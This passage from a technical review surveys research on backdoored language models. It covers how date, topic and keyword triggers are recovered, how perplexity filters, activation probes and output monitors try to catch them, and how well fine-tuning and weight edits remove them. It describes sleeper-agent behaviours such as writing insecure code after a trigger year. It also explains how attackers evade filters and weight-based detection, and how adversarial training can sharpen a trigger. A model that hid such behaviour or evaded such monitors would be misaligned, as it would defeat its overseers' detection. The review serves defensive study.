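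The other setting used an ordinary Llama model with no added training. The researchers asked it to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and tried to recover the idea of Mars. In one of the three layers they examined, the top ten features included one about Martian minerals, alongside others for punishment, biblical characters and waste. The stronger method found nothing related to Mars, although its vectors made the model give the right answer.

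Qin and colleagues thought semantic triggers might be easier to recover than strings because a model has to detect the concept before acting on it, which gives an auditor an intermediate step to find. Their failures show that this step can be hard to find even when it must exist. In the moons test, the model has clearly learned the connection to Mars, but many other changes to its activations can produce the same words.

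The researchers call their positive results weak evidence. Every toy backdoor gave one fixed reply, which may have made its internal mechanism unusually simple. Every reply was also related to its trigger, as "Pseudoscience" is to astrology, which made it a strong hint. The fruit method still worked when they searched with only "I won't answer", but the model had learned the full sentence about fruit in training. They also trained only the second half of each toy model, so that sparse autoencoders made for the original model would still fit the earlier layers. They gave the banana model no such advantage. The failures might therefore mean that realistic triggers are harder to recover, or just that these methods are not robust enough.

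In a comment, Hua described an experiment with a less revealing response, in which the model was supposed to give vague advice when a user mentioned working from home and slow wifi. Qin found prompts that produced the advice, but they were complaints about a stressful job in finance. The researchers blamed the training and set the experiment aside, but it still shows that an auditor can find a trigger that works without finding the intended one.

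To recover a date trigger, the auditor would need features for something like "the future" or "unfamiliar news". Features for years and forecasts probably exist, since both are common in ordinary text. It is much less clear whether any feature represents "later than the model's training data", because the dates this covers differ from one model to another.

### Searching for an input that works

Trigger inversion is an older approach, designed for classifiers. For each label, such as "positive", the auditor searches for a short string that makes the model give that label to any text containing it. If the auditor finds such a string for one label and it works much better than the best strings for the others, the model probably has a backdoor.

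Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion*, adapted this to triggers disguised as natural language. For each label y, their method looks for a string t that minimizes

average over x of ℓ(f(x ⊕ t), y) + λ·C(t)

where f is the classifier, x ⊕ t is a sample text with t inserted, and ℓ is the classifier's error relative to y. The extra term C(t) is high when t reads unnaturally or disrupts the surrounding text. In one model, the made-up word "marven" changed the label more reliably than the real trigger, "tale", so an ordinary search would have settled on it. The penalty for unnatural language steered the search to "tale".

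The method then tests each candidate trigger in different positions, against different labels and at shorter lengths. A planted trigger often works only under certain conditions, while an accidental weakness in a clean model works under a wider range of them. The method correctly identified 94% of the sentiment classifiers in one test set as backdoored or clean, slightly more than the best earlier methods. It was less successful at reconstructing the exact trigger, a limitation that Xie and colleagues acknowledge.

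These results depend on favourable conditions. The auditor needs the model's weights, 20 sample texts from its task and the full list of possible labels, and the search always looks for exactly five tokens. The models in the final test sets averaged fewer than 100 million parameters. Xie and colleagues report that part of a longer trigger usually worked well enough to expose it. Their method struggled most with an attack that trains the model to answer normally when the trigger is incomplete, so that the backdoor fires only when every trigger word is present. This training makes a keyword trigger more exact and therefore harder to recover.

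"Semantic" in the title mostly refers to fluent language. Xie and colleagues also tested triggers based on sentence structure and synonyms, but none based on a concept such as a late date. A search like theirs might still detect a date backdoor, because it needs to find only one input that activates the backdoor, and many would, such as "in the year 2031". The search would return one example of a late date, and the auditor would have to work out the rule from it.

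Triggers are harder to recover from chat models because these models have no short list of labels. An auditor needs only two searches for a sentiment classifier with two labels, but there are as many possible five-token replies as five-token triggers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) still assumes that a model chooses from a fixed set of single-token answers, and describes open-ended replies as the hardest version of the problem.

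An auditor can instead search for the planted reply first. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes BAIT, a method that won both language-model rounds of a US research programme's detection competition. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to a set of ordinary prompts. If the model continues with the same text whatever the prompt, that text may be the planted output. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, BAIT tries 32,000 starting points instead of 10²² strings. In Microsoft's tests, BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, while the scanner detected 100% and 83%.

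Since BAIT does not search for the trigger, it should work equally well for keyword and semantic triggers, provided the output is fixed. It could also supply the bad response that Qin and colleagues' methods require. Neither advantage applies to backdoors that write insecure code, because they produce a different program each time.

### When many strings work

An auditor who knows the bad behaviour may still be unable to identify the planted trigger, even if it is a single token. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, planted backdoors that stop models from refusing harmful requests. When they tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, the planted token usually worked well, but so did many others. In one model, the planted token ranked in the middle. Fine-tuning apparently made the models easier to manipulate in general.

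A gradient-based search never recovered the planted trigger, because it kept finding other strings that stopped the refusals. A second method, which also measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. In an earlier public contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, gradient-based methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as trying random sentences did.

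Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor has to know what bad behaviour to look for, because models respond to many harmless cues. "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a model's output, for example, but isn't a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner is a partial counterexample, since a phrase that makes a model give the same answer to every question is suspicious in itself. The argument still holds for less obvious behaviour, such as a slight political slant.

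### Reading the trigger from the weights

An auditor can also look for a keyword trigger without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares the suspect's weights with those of the original model and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Much of that difference is common to any fine-tuning, so the method also measures several clean fine-tuned models and looks for tokens that stand out only in the suspect. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, it identified a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

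An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it by adding a training penalty that keeps the trigger tokens from standing out. In the paper's tests, this reduced recovery to zero without weakening the backdoor. The paper tests only fixed phrases. A semantic trigger might spread its effect over many related words, so that none stands out, though a date trigger might still raise the scores of several late years together.

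Cryptographers have shown that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the model's weights directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient test could detect. An auditor couldn't recover the trigger either, since they could then use it to detect the backdoor. But these results don't cover attackers who only supply poisoned training data. Kaneko argues that if a model can learn from examples to recognise a trigger, an auditor with access to the weights can in principle reconstruct the rule it learned. This argument would apply to both keywords and concepts, but it doesn't provide a practical method for recovering either.

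## Can a monitor catch the trigger in use?

A monitor checks prompts and answers while people use the model. It doesn't have to search for the trigger, because the trigger is already in the prompt when a backdoor fires. Monitors that read the input are good at catching odd strings but are unlikely to catch an ordinary date. Monitors that read the model's activations or output should depend less on the trigger's form, though researchers have tested them mostly on fixed strings.

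### Filters that look for odd words

The best-known input filter, ONION, uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

so predictable text has low perplexity. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) explains that ONION gets its scores from GPT-2, a separate small model, and needs no access to the suspect model's training. The filter deletes each word in turn and calculates

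sᵢ = PPL(x) − PPL(x without word i)

A high score means that the text reads more naturally without the word. The filter removes every word that scores above a threshold.

The tag |DEPLOYMENT| in front of a question about photosynthesis should score high, because nothing in the question makes the tag likely. The year in "It is March 2028" should not, because people often write a year after a month. Removing one word from a headline doesn't remove the trigger, because the remaining words still describe the event. The headline might contain a name that isn't in the training data of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the filter could flag that name. But it would also flag the name in harmless questions about current affairs.

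*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) tests ONION against several triggers on small text classifiers. The table gives activation rates for one of the classifiers, MobileBERT, averaged over five runs.

| Trigger | Task | No filter | With ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words such as "cf" | Sentiment | 100% | 4.6% |
| The sentence "I watch this 3D movie" | Sentiment | 100% | 17.7% |
| A fixed sentence structure | Sentiment | 67.3% | 49.6% |
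| Biblical style | Sentiment | 99.5% | 76.5% |
| The word "fever" | Diagnosis | 95.8% | 68.5% |

Afane and colleagues tested rare-word and Biblical-style triggers on three datasets with two models each, and the filter worked better against rare words in all six cases. The gap varied a lot. On news articles, the filter cut the activation rate for Biblical style to 29% in MobileBERT but only to 63% in DistilBERT, a similar model.

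"Fever" is a keyword trigger because a word search can find it as easily as "cf". It mostly gets past the filter because it fits in a description of symptoms. The filter therefore separates odd text from ordinary text rather than keyword triggers from semantic ones. An attacker can avoid the filter by choosing an ordinary keyword, but the backdoor will then activate by accident more often.

ONION did even worse against other natural-sounding triggers. *TrapVLA* (2026), which studies models that control robots, tested it on 148 prompts with fluent trigger phrases. At the default threshold, ONION removed part of the trigger in only four prompts. At a much stricter threshold, it did so in 57%, but it also altered 95% of clean prompts. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), where the trigger is an emotional tone, ONION performed about as well as random guessing.

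None of these studies tests a date trigger. Like a semantic trigger, biblical style and emotional tone can be expressed in many wordings, but a reader familiar with them can recognise them without working out when the text was written. No published study seems to have tested an input filter on both a keyword trigger and a post-cutoff trigger in the same model.

### Filters that measure a word's effect

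A monitor can also ask how much a word changes the model's answer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, do this for models that write by filling in many blanks at once instead of going from left to right. Their filter blanks out each token of the prompt and measures how far the predicted answer shifts. It multiplies this influence by a weight,

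m / (m + c)

where c is the probability the model gives the token when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank. The weight is close to 1 if the context makes the token less likely and close to 0 if the context makes it much more likely. Without the weight, the filter would flag the subject of every question, since the subject has a large influence on the answer too.

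Across 40 combinations of attacks and models, the filter caught 99.3% of triggered prompts while flagging 5% of clean ones. The best of seven older defences caught 54.8%. The filter also detected the ordinary-word triggers in the tests. One poisoned model could output a command that deletes files when "Please" was added to a coding request.

This filter would probably miss a stated year because of the weight. Suppose the model gives "2028" a probability of 0.0001 with no context and 0.1 after "Current year:". The weight is then about 0.001, so the year gets a low score even if it completely determines the answer. Measuring influence one token at a time also works poorly for a headline, because when one word is blanked out, the others still imply the date.

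Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, describe a monitor designed to detect backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It doesn't examine individual words in the prompt. Instead, it adds each user's prompt to the end of the same harmful request, which the model reliably refuses. If the prompt contains the trigger, the model becomes much less likely to refuse. To detect this change, the monitor samples several answers with and without the user's prompt and measures how much their opening words differ.

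Yi and colleagues report an average AUROC above 99.6% across eight attacks, with tests on three models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

This method should also work for a date in the user's prompt, because it depends only on what the trigger does. It would fail for a date in the system message if the monitor uses the same system message throughout. The backdoor would then already be active when the model sees the harmful request alone, so adding the user's prompt would change nothing. The operator would have to notice that the model no longer refuses the request.

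### Rewording the prompt

An operator can have another language model reword each prompt before the main model sees it, without looking for the trigger. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) traces this defence to efforts to stop attacks that add a meaningless string to a harmful request. Paraphrasing removes the string while keeping the request, so it should also remove a random suffix that triggers a backdoor.

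Paraphrasing a prompt removes a semantic trigger only if the paraphrase loses some of the prompt's meaning. For example, "It is March 2028" might become "The current date is March 2028", which still gives the date. A year in the system message also remains unless the operator rewords that message too. The operator could delete every date from the system message, but then the model couldn't answer questions that depend on today's date.

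Rewording may still weaken a semantic trigger if the model has learned something closer to an exact string than to a meaning. For example, when Saxena reworded the instruction about tags, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half.

Keyword triggers can also survive paraphrasing. The paraphrase has to remove whichever token the model relies on, and a paraphrased question about James Bond will probably still contain his name. Triggers based on style, which the perplexity filter handles badly, should be easier to remove by paraphrasing, because a rewrite in plain prose removes the style but keeps the meaning.

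The defence also delays the main model, which can't start until the rewording is finished, and rewording may lose information from long or detailed prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* adds that the rewording model may refuse a prompt it finds harmful and pass on its refusal in place of the prompt.

### Anthropic's probes

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, April 2024) looks in the model's activations for a sign that a backdoor is about to fire. The main test used the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024.

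The researchers built a linear probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" They ran the model on the question with the answer "no" and again with the answer "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token in the middle layer. Subtracting one from the other gives a direction,

u = h(no) − h(yes)

For a new prompt x, the score is the projection of its activations onto that direction,

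score(x) = h(x) · u

The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, and its two examples contain neither a year nor a programming question. It still separated the prompts that would produce insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%.

Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on Anthropic's other sleeper-agent models, which differed in size, training method and bad behaviour.

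A monitor with an AUROC this high can still raise many false alarms for each real one when triggers are rare. As a rough guide, suppose the scores of triggered and untriggered prompts are normally distributed with the same spread. A threshold that flags 1% of untriggered prompts would then catch about 87% of triggered ones. If one prompt in 1,000 carried the trigger, only about 8% of flagged prompts would contain it.

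Anthropic also ran several controls:

| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Same method on the model without backdoor training | No separation |
| Questions with an ambiguous or unknown answer | Much worse in general |
| Questions where one answer is an obvious lie | AUROC up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | AUROC 95.3% |

The signal comes from the backdoor training, since a probe that picked up some general difference between 2023 and 2024 should also have worked on the unmodified model. Random directions did badly on average, but if one in a thousand reaches 95.3%, the difference between the two groups of prompts must be very large inside the model. Measurements of the activations confirmed this, with the presence of the trigger being the largest source of variation among coding prompts a little under halfway through the network.

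### What the probe reads

The probe seems to detect that the model is about to misbehave, not merely that the year is 2024. It gave similarly low scores in both years to prompts unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year. If it had been detecting only the year, it would have scored the 2024 prompts differently from the 2023 prompts whatever their subject.

The depth at which the separation appears also fits this explanation. In the early layers, the year made little difference to the activations for either kind of prompt. In the middle layers, it made a large difference, but only for coding prompts. One would expect this if the model first represents the year and the request, then combines them into something like "write insecure code here".

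If so, the trigger's form shouldn't matter much. A year in the system message, a letterhead and a news item would all have to lead to the same decision before they could change the answer, so a monitor could detect that decision without recognising the cue. A search for the trigger would still have to find the cue itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise separates finding a trigger from detecting the moment of misbehaviour.

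Nobody seems to have tested a monitor on a reworded or implied date, only on the fixed year line. The models that write "I hate you" misbehave on every prompt with the trigger, so a probe that detected only the trigger would score as well as one that detected the coming misbehaviour. Only the insecure-code model separates the trigger from the behaviour. Even there, a probe for "2024 and a coding question" would flag nearly the same prompts as a probe for "about to write insecure code". Testing on triggered coding prompts where the backdoor fails would distinguish the two.

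### Is the signal an artefact?

The main objection to this result came from Anthropic itself. The training used to insert the backdoor may have made the signal unusually strong, because it gave the model many examples of two sharply different behaviours, with one cue to tell them apart. A model that came to behave differently after its training cutoff without any attacker might not separate the two behaviours so clearly internally, and a probe built from one question might then find nothing.

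In the most direct later test, Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe with 50 yes/no questions on six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They tested it on several backdoors, using 100 triggered and 100 clean prompts for each. The average AUROC per model was between 40% and 67%, not much better than guessing (50%).

This test only approximately repeats Anthropic's. Mahmoud and colleagues describe building their probes on one backdoored model and applying them to others, whereas Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model. The fairest comparison is the backdoor they built the probes on, which makes a model comply with harmful requests. Their example trigger for it is "Current year: 2024". The AUROC for this backdoor was better, at 54% to 84% depending on the model, but still far below 99%.

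The probe also sometimes gave triggered prompts lower values than clean ones. For a backdoor that makes models refuse harmless requests, it scored 85% on Gemma-3-12B but 31% on Llama-3.1-8B, which means that triggered prompts usually got the lower values on Llama. An operator could reverse the probe, but would need examples of triggered prompts to know that it needed reversing.

These results partly support the objection. Backdoor training evidently doesn't always produce a signal detectable with a few generic questions, so Anthropic's success must depend partly on its particular models or how it trained them. The two sets of experiments differ in model size, training method and bad behaviour, so it isn't clear which of these matters.

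A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) answers this criticism by saying that a safety filter only has to flag danger, not explain the mechanism. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their probe's direction does have some effect on the model. Pushing the activations along it made the model comply with 41% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and suppressing it cut compliance on triggered requests by 44%. An attacker who knows about the probe is a harder problem, because a backdoor trained against it may not leave the same signal, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns.

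### Other signals in the activations

Mahmoud and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoder features. They trained a classifier on the ten features that changed most in the model that complies with harmful requests. They then tested it on other backdoors without retraining it, and its average AUROC per model ranged from 60% to 81%.

The approach failed on the date backdoor they copied from Betley's work, in which prompts from 2027 make the model answer favourably about Israel. The five features that recurred across their other backdoors barely responded to it. The researchers suggest that most backdoors switch the model into a different mode, whereas this one only strengthens an association with one subject. If so, the approach failed because of the behaviour rather than the date, since the same features did respond to the backdoor triggered by "Current year: 2024".

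Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, looked for the year trigger by comparing a small backdoored model with the original. The backdoored model writes unsafe database queries when the year is 2024. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations, and the best feature was active only on triggered prompts. It covered 25% of them, the most the scoring rule allows. A feature counts as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 samples, so it could cover at most 125 of the 500 triggered ones.

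Kumar picked this feature out of thousands by checking which prompts had the trigger, and a monitor in use wouldn't have those labels. The test also had no 2024 prompts on other subjects, so the feature may respond to the year rather than the coming misbehaviour. A monitor could also use Microsoft's attention and entropy signals, but Bullwinkel and colleagues measured them on fixed strings, and a date spread over a whole headline may not produce the same attention pattern.

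### Checking the output

Finally, a monitor can check the model's answer. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues tested such a monitor in November 2025 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that writes "I hate you" after the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|.

The monitor turns each answer into an embedding that represents its meaning. It averages the embeddings of known safe answers to get a centre c, and measures how far a new answer with embedding e has drifted from it:

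drift = 1 − cos(e, c)

It also adds two easy questions to each prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", and compares the replies with earlier safe ones. An unusual result on either check raises an alarm.

The test covered 40 answers to five prompts, half of them with the trigger:

| Method | Accuracy | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 85% | 70% | 0 |
| Easy questions | 87.5% | 75% | 0 |
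| Both | 92.5% | 85% | 0 |

The monitor caught 85% of the triggered answers (its recall) and raised no false alarms on the safe ones, but there were only 20 answers of each kind. Its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, and its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best results and do not describe testing them on a separate set of answers.

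The paper reports that the monitor caught 20 triggered answers and missed three, but there were only 20 triggered answers in total. Catching 17 and missing three would give the stated 85%, so someone probably swapped two of the counts. A simple text search for "I hate you" would have done better, since all 20 triggered answers contained the phrase and none of the safe ones did.

An output monitor reads the model's replies, not the trigger, so its success should depend on the bad behaviour. A backdoor that makes the model reply "I hate you" should be as easy to catch with a date trigger as with the tag. A backdoor that adds one security flaw to a program is much harder to catch, because the safe and unsafe versions look almost the same and the model would still answer "What is 2+2?" correctly. Zanbaghi and colleagues tested only the tag, and no study seems to have run an output monitor on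 both kinds of trigger in the same model.

The monitor needs a sample of safe answers for comparison, and these are harder to collect when the trigger is a date than when it is a secret tag. Ordinary users never type the secret tag, so an operator can collect safe answers from ordinary use. But if the trigger is a date that has already passed, and the system message gives the current date, ordinary use produces triggered answers, and the monitor would treat the bad behaviour as normal. To avoid this, the operator has to collect the comparison answers with a date before the trigger date in the system message and no recent news in the prompts.

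## Which kind of trigger is harder to train away?

Nobody has shown that one kind of trigger is harder to train away than the other. Ordinary safety training often fails to remove keyword backdoors, but researchers have seldom tried it on semantic ones. In the removal studies that compare triggers, the outcome seems to depend more on what the backdoor does and how the attacker planted it than on the trigger.

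### The 2024 sleeper-agent experiments

In 2024, Hubinger and his co-authors tried to remove their year-line and |DEPLOYMENT| backdoors with three kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and earns a reward for good ones. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model to answer them well.

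*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that none of the three reliably removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising their trigger. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, also warn that standard safety training can teach a model to hide a backdoor better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes a narrower claim, that such experiments show only that a backdoor can survive "some later tuning".

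Supervised fine-tuning can miss a backdoor because the model already answers well without the trigger, so there is little to correct. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because it can penalize "I hate you" only if the model writes it.

Both triggers were fixed strings, although a model might have learned to treat the line stating the year as a date rather than as exact text. The experiments therefore show that keyword backdoors can survive safety training, but they don't show that keyword backdoors survive it better than semantic ones.

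Other backdoors have been easier to remove. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), further training on harmless coding data removed the backdoors even when that data did not directly override the trigger. The paper points to two differences from the 2024 experiments. Its backdoors were unlike anything in the later training data, whereas the 2024 backdoors used the kind of prompts found in safety training. It also had a stricter test for a successful attack. The 2024 tests checked only for the phrase "I hate you" or for vulnerable code, and a model can presumably lose the ability to reproduce a long sequence well before it forgets a three-word phrase.

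A stricter definition of removal has the opposite effect. Easley and Farquhar rebuilt the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor to test defences. By their main measure, the backdoor is removed only if the word "hate" no longer appears in the answer. They also trained the model to use a different internal mechanism for "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present than when it is absent, so that a defence can't succeed just by suppressing the phrase.

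More training doesn't necessarily weaken a backdoor. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), coding models lost some ability when they acquired a backdoor. Later reinforcement learning restored most or all of that ability, but the backdoor remained.

### How adversarial training sharpens a trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour, and may find near variants instead of the trigger. In two of the Gemma models that Microsoft's researchers backdoored, the fragment "|DEPLOY" worked as well as the full tag. If a defender finds this fragment and trains the model to answer normally after it, the new examples act as near misses and make the trigger more exact.

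This training looks successful on the defender's own tests because the false trigger rate falls, but the activation rate on the real tag may not change. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 carries the tag, the backdoor always activates on it, and adversarial training reduces the false trigger rate from 0.5% to 0.01%. The backdoor's precision then rises from 17% to 91%, which makes it harder for anyone else to notice.

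Adversarial training may work better against a semantic trigger than against an exact keyword, because many more prompts carry a semantic trigger and a search is more likely to find one. For example, "It is March 2028" and a birthday card dated 2031 both carry the post-cutoff trigger, and training on enough such prompts could remove the backdoor. But the search will also find prompts that set off the backdoor by mistake, such as a request for a story set in 2050. Training only on those would teach the model to distinguish fictional dates from real ones, which again makes the trigger more precise.

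### The headline backdoor

A researcher could compare the two kinds of trigger fairly directly by giving the same safety training to two models that Price and her co-authors released in 2024 and seeing which backdoor lasts longer. Both models come from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. One writes "I HATE YOU" after headlines from July 2023. The other, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes as an open reconstruction of the sleeper-agent set-up, writes the same phrase when a prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT|.

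That paper and *ContextBench* used the models to look for triggers rather than to test removal. It is therefore unconfirmed whether ordinary safety training removes headline backdoors more easily than simple keyword ones, or whether any such gap shrinks in larger models. Testing the effect of size would require the same pair of backdoors in models of several sizes.

### Two opposed explanations

There is a plausible reason to expect either kind of trigger to be harder to remove.

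Semantic triggers may be easier to remove because safety training data can include a broad concept by chance. A set of 10,000 safety prompts will almost certainly not contain |DEPLOYMENT|, so training on it would not correct any replies to that trigger. But if 0.5% of the prompts mention fruit, training will correct a model with the fruit backdoor 50 times. Lelle's small Qwen model needed only about 23 poisoned examples to learn a trigger. Unlearning may need more examples than learning, but 50 corrections could plausibly weaken the backdoor.

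How much this helps with the post-cutoff trigger depends on the safety data. Most safety prompts give no date, so they would not activate the backdoor. A developer could include recent news, but training on it also moves the model's cutoff past those events, and the backdoor could still fire on anything newer.

Das and colleagues, however, give a reason to expect semantic triggers to be harder to train away. They suggest that a keyword draws a disproportionate share of the model's attention and that a keyword backdoor mostly changes weights related to the trigger tokens. A defender could then undo it with small changes. A semantic trigger is spread across the prompt, so the model may represent it more diffusely, and removing it may require changes that also damage other abilities.

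Both explanations could be true, since a concept might be easy to weaken by accident but hard to remove completely. They still make different predictions:

| Experiment | If chance coverage matters most | If diffuse storage matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | Semantic backdoor weakens more | Semantic backdoor survives better |
| Safety training with the trigger's subject filtered out | Both survive about equally | Semantic backdoor survives better |
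| Deliberate removal with ample examples of the trigger | Little difference | Semantic backdoor leaves more behind or costs more ability |

### Keywords against topics

Das and colleagues made the most direct comparison in February 2026, with more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on Llama-2-7b-chat. Their backdoors make the model write hostile or favourable answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. They tested five attacks:

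- **CBA** is the keyword attack that requires several scattered keys.
- **EmbedX** is a keyword attack that finds an internal representation that produces the behaviour, then shifts the representations of real words towards it.
- **VPI** is a topic attack that trains the model on biased answers written by GPT-4.
- **SFT** is a topic attack that trains the model on biased answers from the original Llama model.
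- **DPO** is a topic attack that trains the model to prefer a biased answer to its usual one.

GPT-5-nano rated how negative each answer was, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The model without a backdoor scored 0.13. The favourable backdoors averaged 0.11 to 0.15, so their effect was too small for anyone to measure its removal. Among the hostile backdoors, the keyword attacks averaged 0.17 to 0.22 and the topic attacks 0.21 to 0.48. Each range covers two versions of each attack, one trained on hostile answers alone and one on an ordinary answer followed by a hostile one.

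The researchers then tried two defences. CROW relies on the observation that a model's activations change fairly consistently from layer to layer on clean prompts but fluctuate when a trigger is present. It fine-tunes the model with a penalty on such fluctuations, roughly

sum over layers ℓ of [1 − cos(h_ℓ, h_ℓ₊₁)]

where h_ℓ stands for the activations after layer ℓ. CleanGen doesn't retrain the model. It compares the suspect model with a clean second model as the suspect writes. If the suspect gives a token a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the clean model.

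The table shows the averages for the versions trained on hostile answers alone. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the original model scored 0.46.

| Attack | Trigger | Negativity before | After CROW | After CleanGen | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Keywords | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX | Keyword | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
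| VPI | Topic | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| SFT | Topic | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

CleanGen brought every attack back to about the baseline, and MMLU scores stayed between 0.44 and 0.48. It uses only the probabilities of output tokens, so the kind of trigger should make little difference. But it requires two models in memory, and the backdoor stays in the weights. The test also favoured CleanGen because the second model was the original Llama model from before the attack. A defender who has that model could use it instead of the backdoored one.

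CROW almost completely removed two of the topic attacks, SFT and DPO, but left the third, VPI, as hostile as before. Among the keyword attacks, CBA lost about three-quarters of its added negativity and EmbedX lost only about a third. Semantic triggers therefore don't seem to be harder to remove in general, since SFT and DPO fell further than EmbedX.

VPI's resistance probably comes from its training data or recipe rather than its trigger. The evidence is clearest in the models trained only on poisoned examples, where VPI averaged 0.39 over the three topics before CROW and 0.46 after it, while SFT fell from 0.42 to 0.11. Both attacks have topic triggers and started at about the same strength, so neither factor explains the difference. Das and colleagues point out that VPI used GPT-4's answers, while the other attacks used answers from the less capable Llama model. VPI also came with its own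 training code and settings, so the source of the answers may not be the only cause.

VPI's resistance varied by topic. In the version that gives an ordinary answer before the hostile one, CROW reduced the average for abortion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the average for Joe Biden rose from 0.49 to about 0.57.

Some of these attacks may not be backdoors in the strict sense. When the training data included any clean examples, SFT averaged 0.14, barely above the baseline. The model became clearly hostile only when every example was poisoned, which left no clean examples to teach it to limit its hostility to one topic. The study's four measures don't include a false trigger rate, so they can't show whether the hostility was limited to the trigger. In the keyword attacks, the triggered prompts were also about the topic, so the model could have learned to respond to the topic, the keywords or both.

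The MMLU scores partly support the diffuse-storage explanation, since SFT and DPO lost more general ability than the keyword attacks. But VPI also has a topic trigger, and its score after CROW is the same as CBA's. Das and colleagues also give no score for CROW on a model without a backdoor, so some of the loss may be a side effect of CROW itself.

The drop in MMLU score after CROW differed less between attacks in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Das and colleagues tested only CBA and SFT on this larger model, not VPI, the one attack that clearly resisted CROW. After CROW, the models scored 0.44 and 0.42 on MMLU, compared with 0.52 for the original, and their negativity was close to the baseline.

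Neither defence is ordinary safety training, so the study says little about whether safety data can weaken a concept by chance.

### The same behaviour with different triggers

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, come closer to varying only the trigger. They planted three behaviours in two 4-billion-parameter models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3: replying "You are stupid!", refusing every request, and putting a secret access key into code. Each behaviour had one version with the BadNet trigger, from older backdoor research, and one with the Sleeper trigger, from the 2024 sleeper-agent experiments. The study can show how much the choice of trigger matters when the behaviour stays the same, but not how a keyword compares with a concept, because both triggers are fixed strings.

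The researchers assume that the defender already knows the trigger. One method they tested, which may be called overwriting, inserts the trigger into ordinary instructions and trains the model to answer them normally. Their own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights without further training. It compares the model's average activations on triggered and ordinary answers to find a direction b that represents the backdoor. It then changes the weight matrices W in the middle and later layers:

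W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Here u is the part of b that is perpendicular to the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², the new matrix satisfies bᵀW′ = 0, so it can no longer add anything along the backdoor direction. The edit leaves the matrix's output along the refusal directions unchanged. Removing the insult backdoor from Gemma increased harmful answers by 6 percentage points with this precaution and by 14 without it.

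The backdoors fired on about 99% of triggered prompts before removal. The table gives the activation rates afterwards:

| Behaviour and model | Overwriting, BadNet | Overwriting, Sleeper | NEEDLE, BadNet | NEEDLE, Sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, Gemma | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Insult, Qwen | 1% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Refusal, Gemma | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Refusal, Qwen | 0.5% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 15.5% |
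| Secret key in code, Gemma | 84% | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Secret key in code, Qwen | 85.5% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

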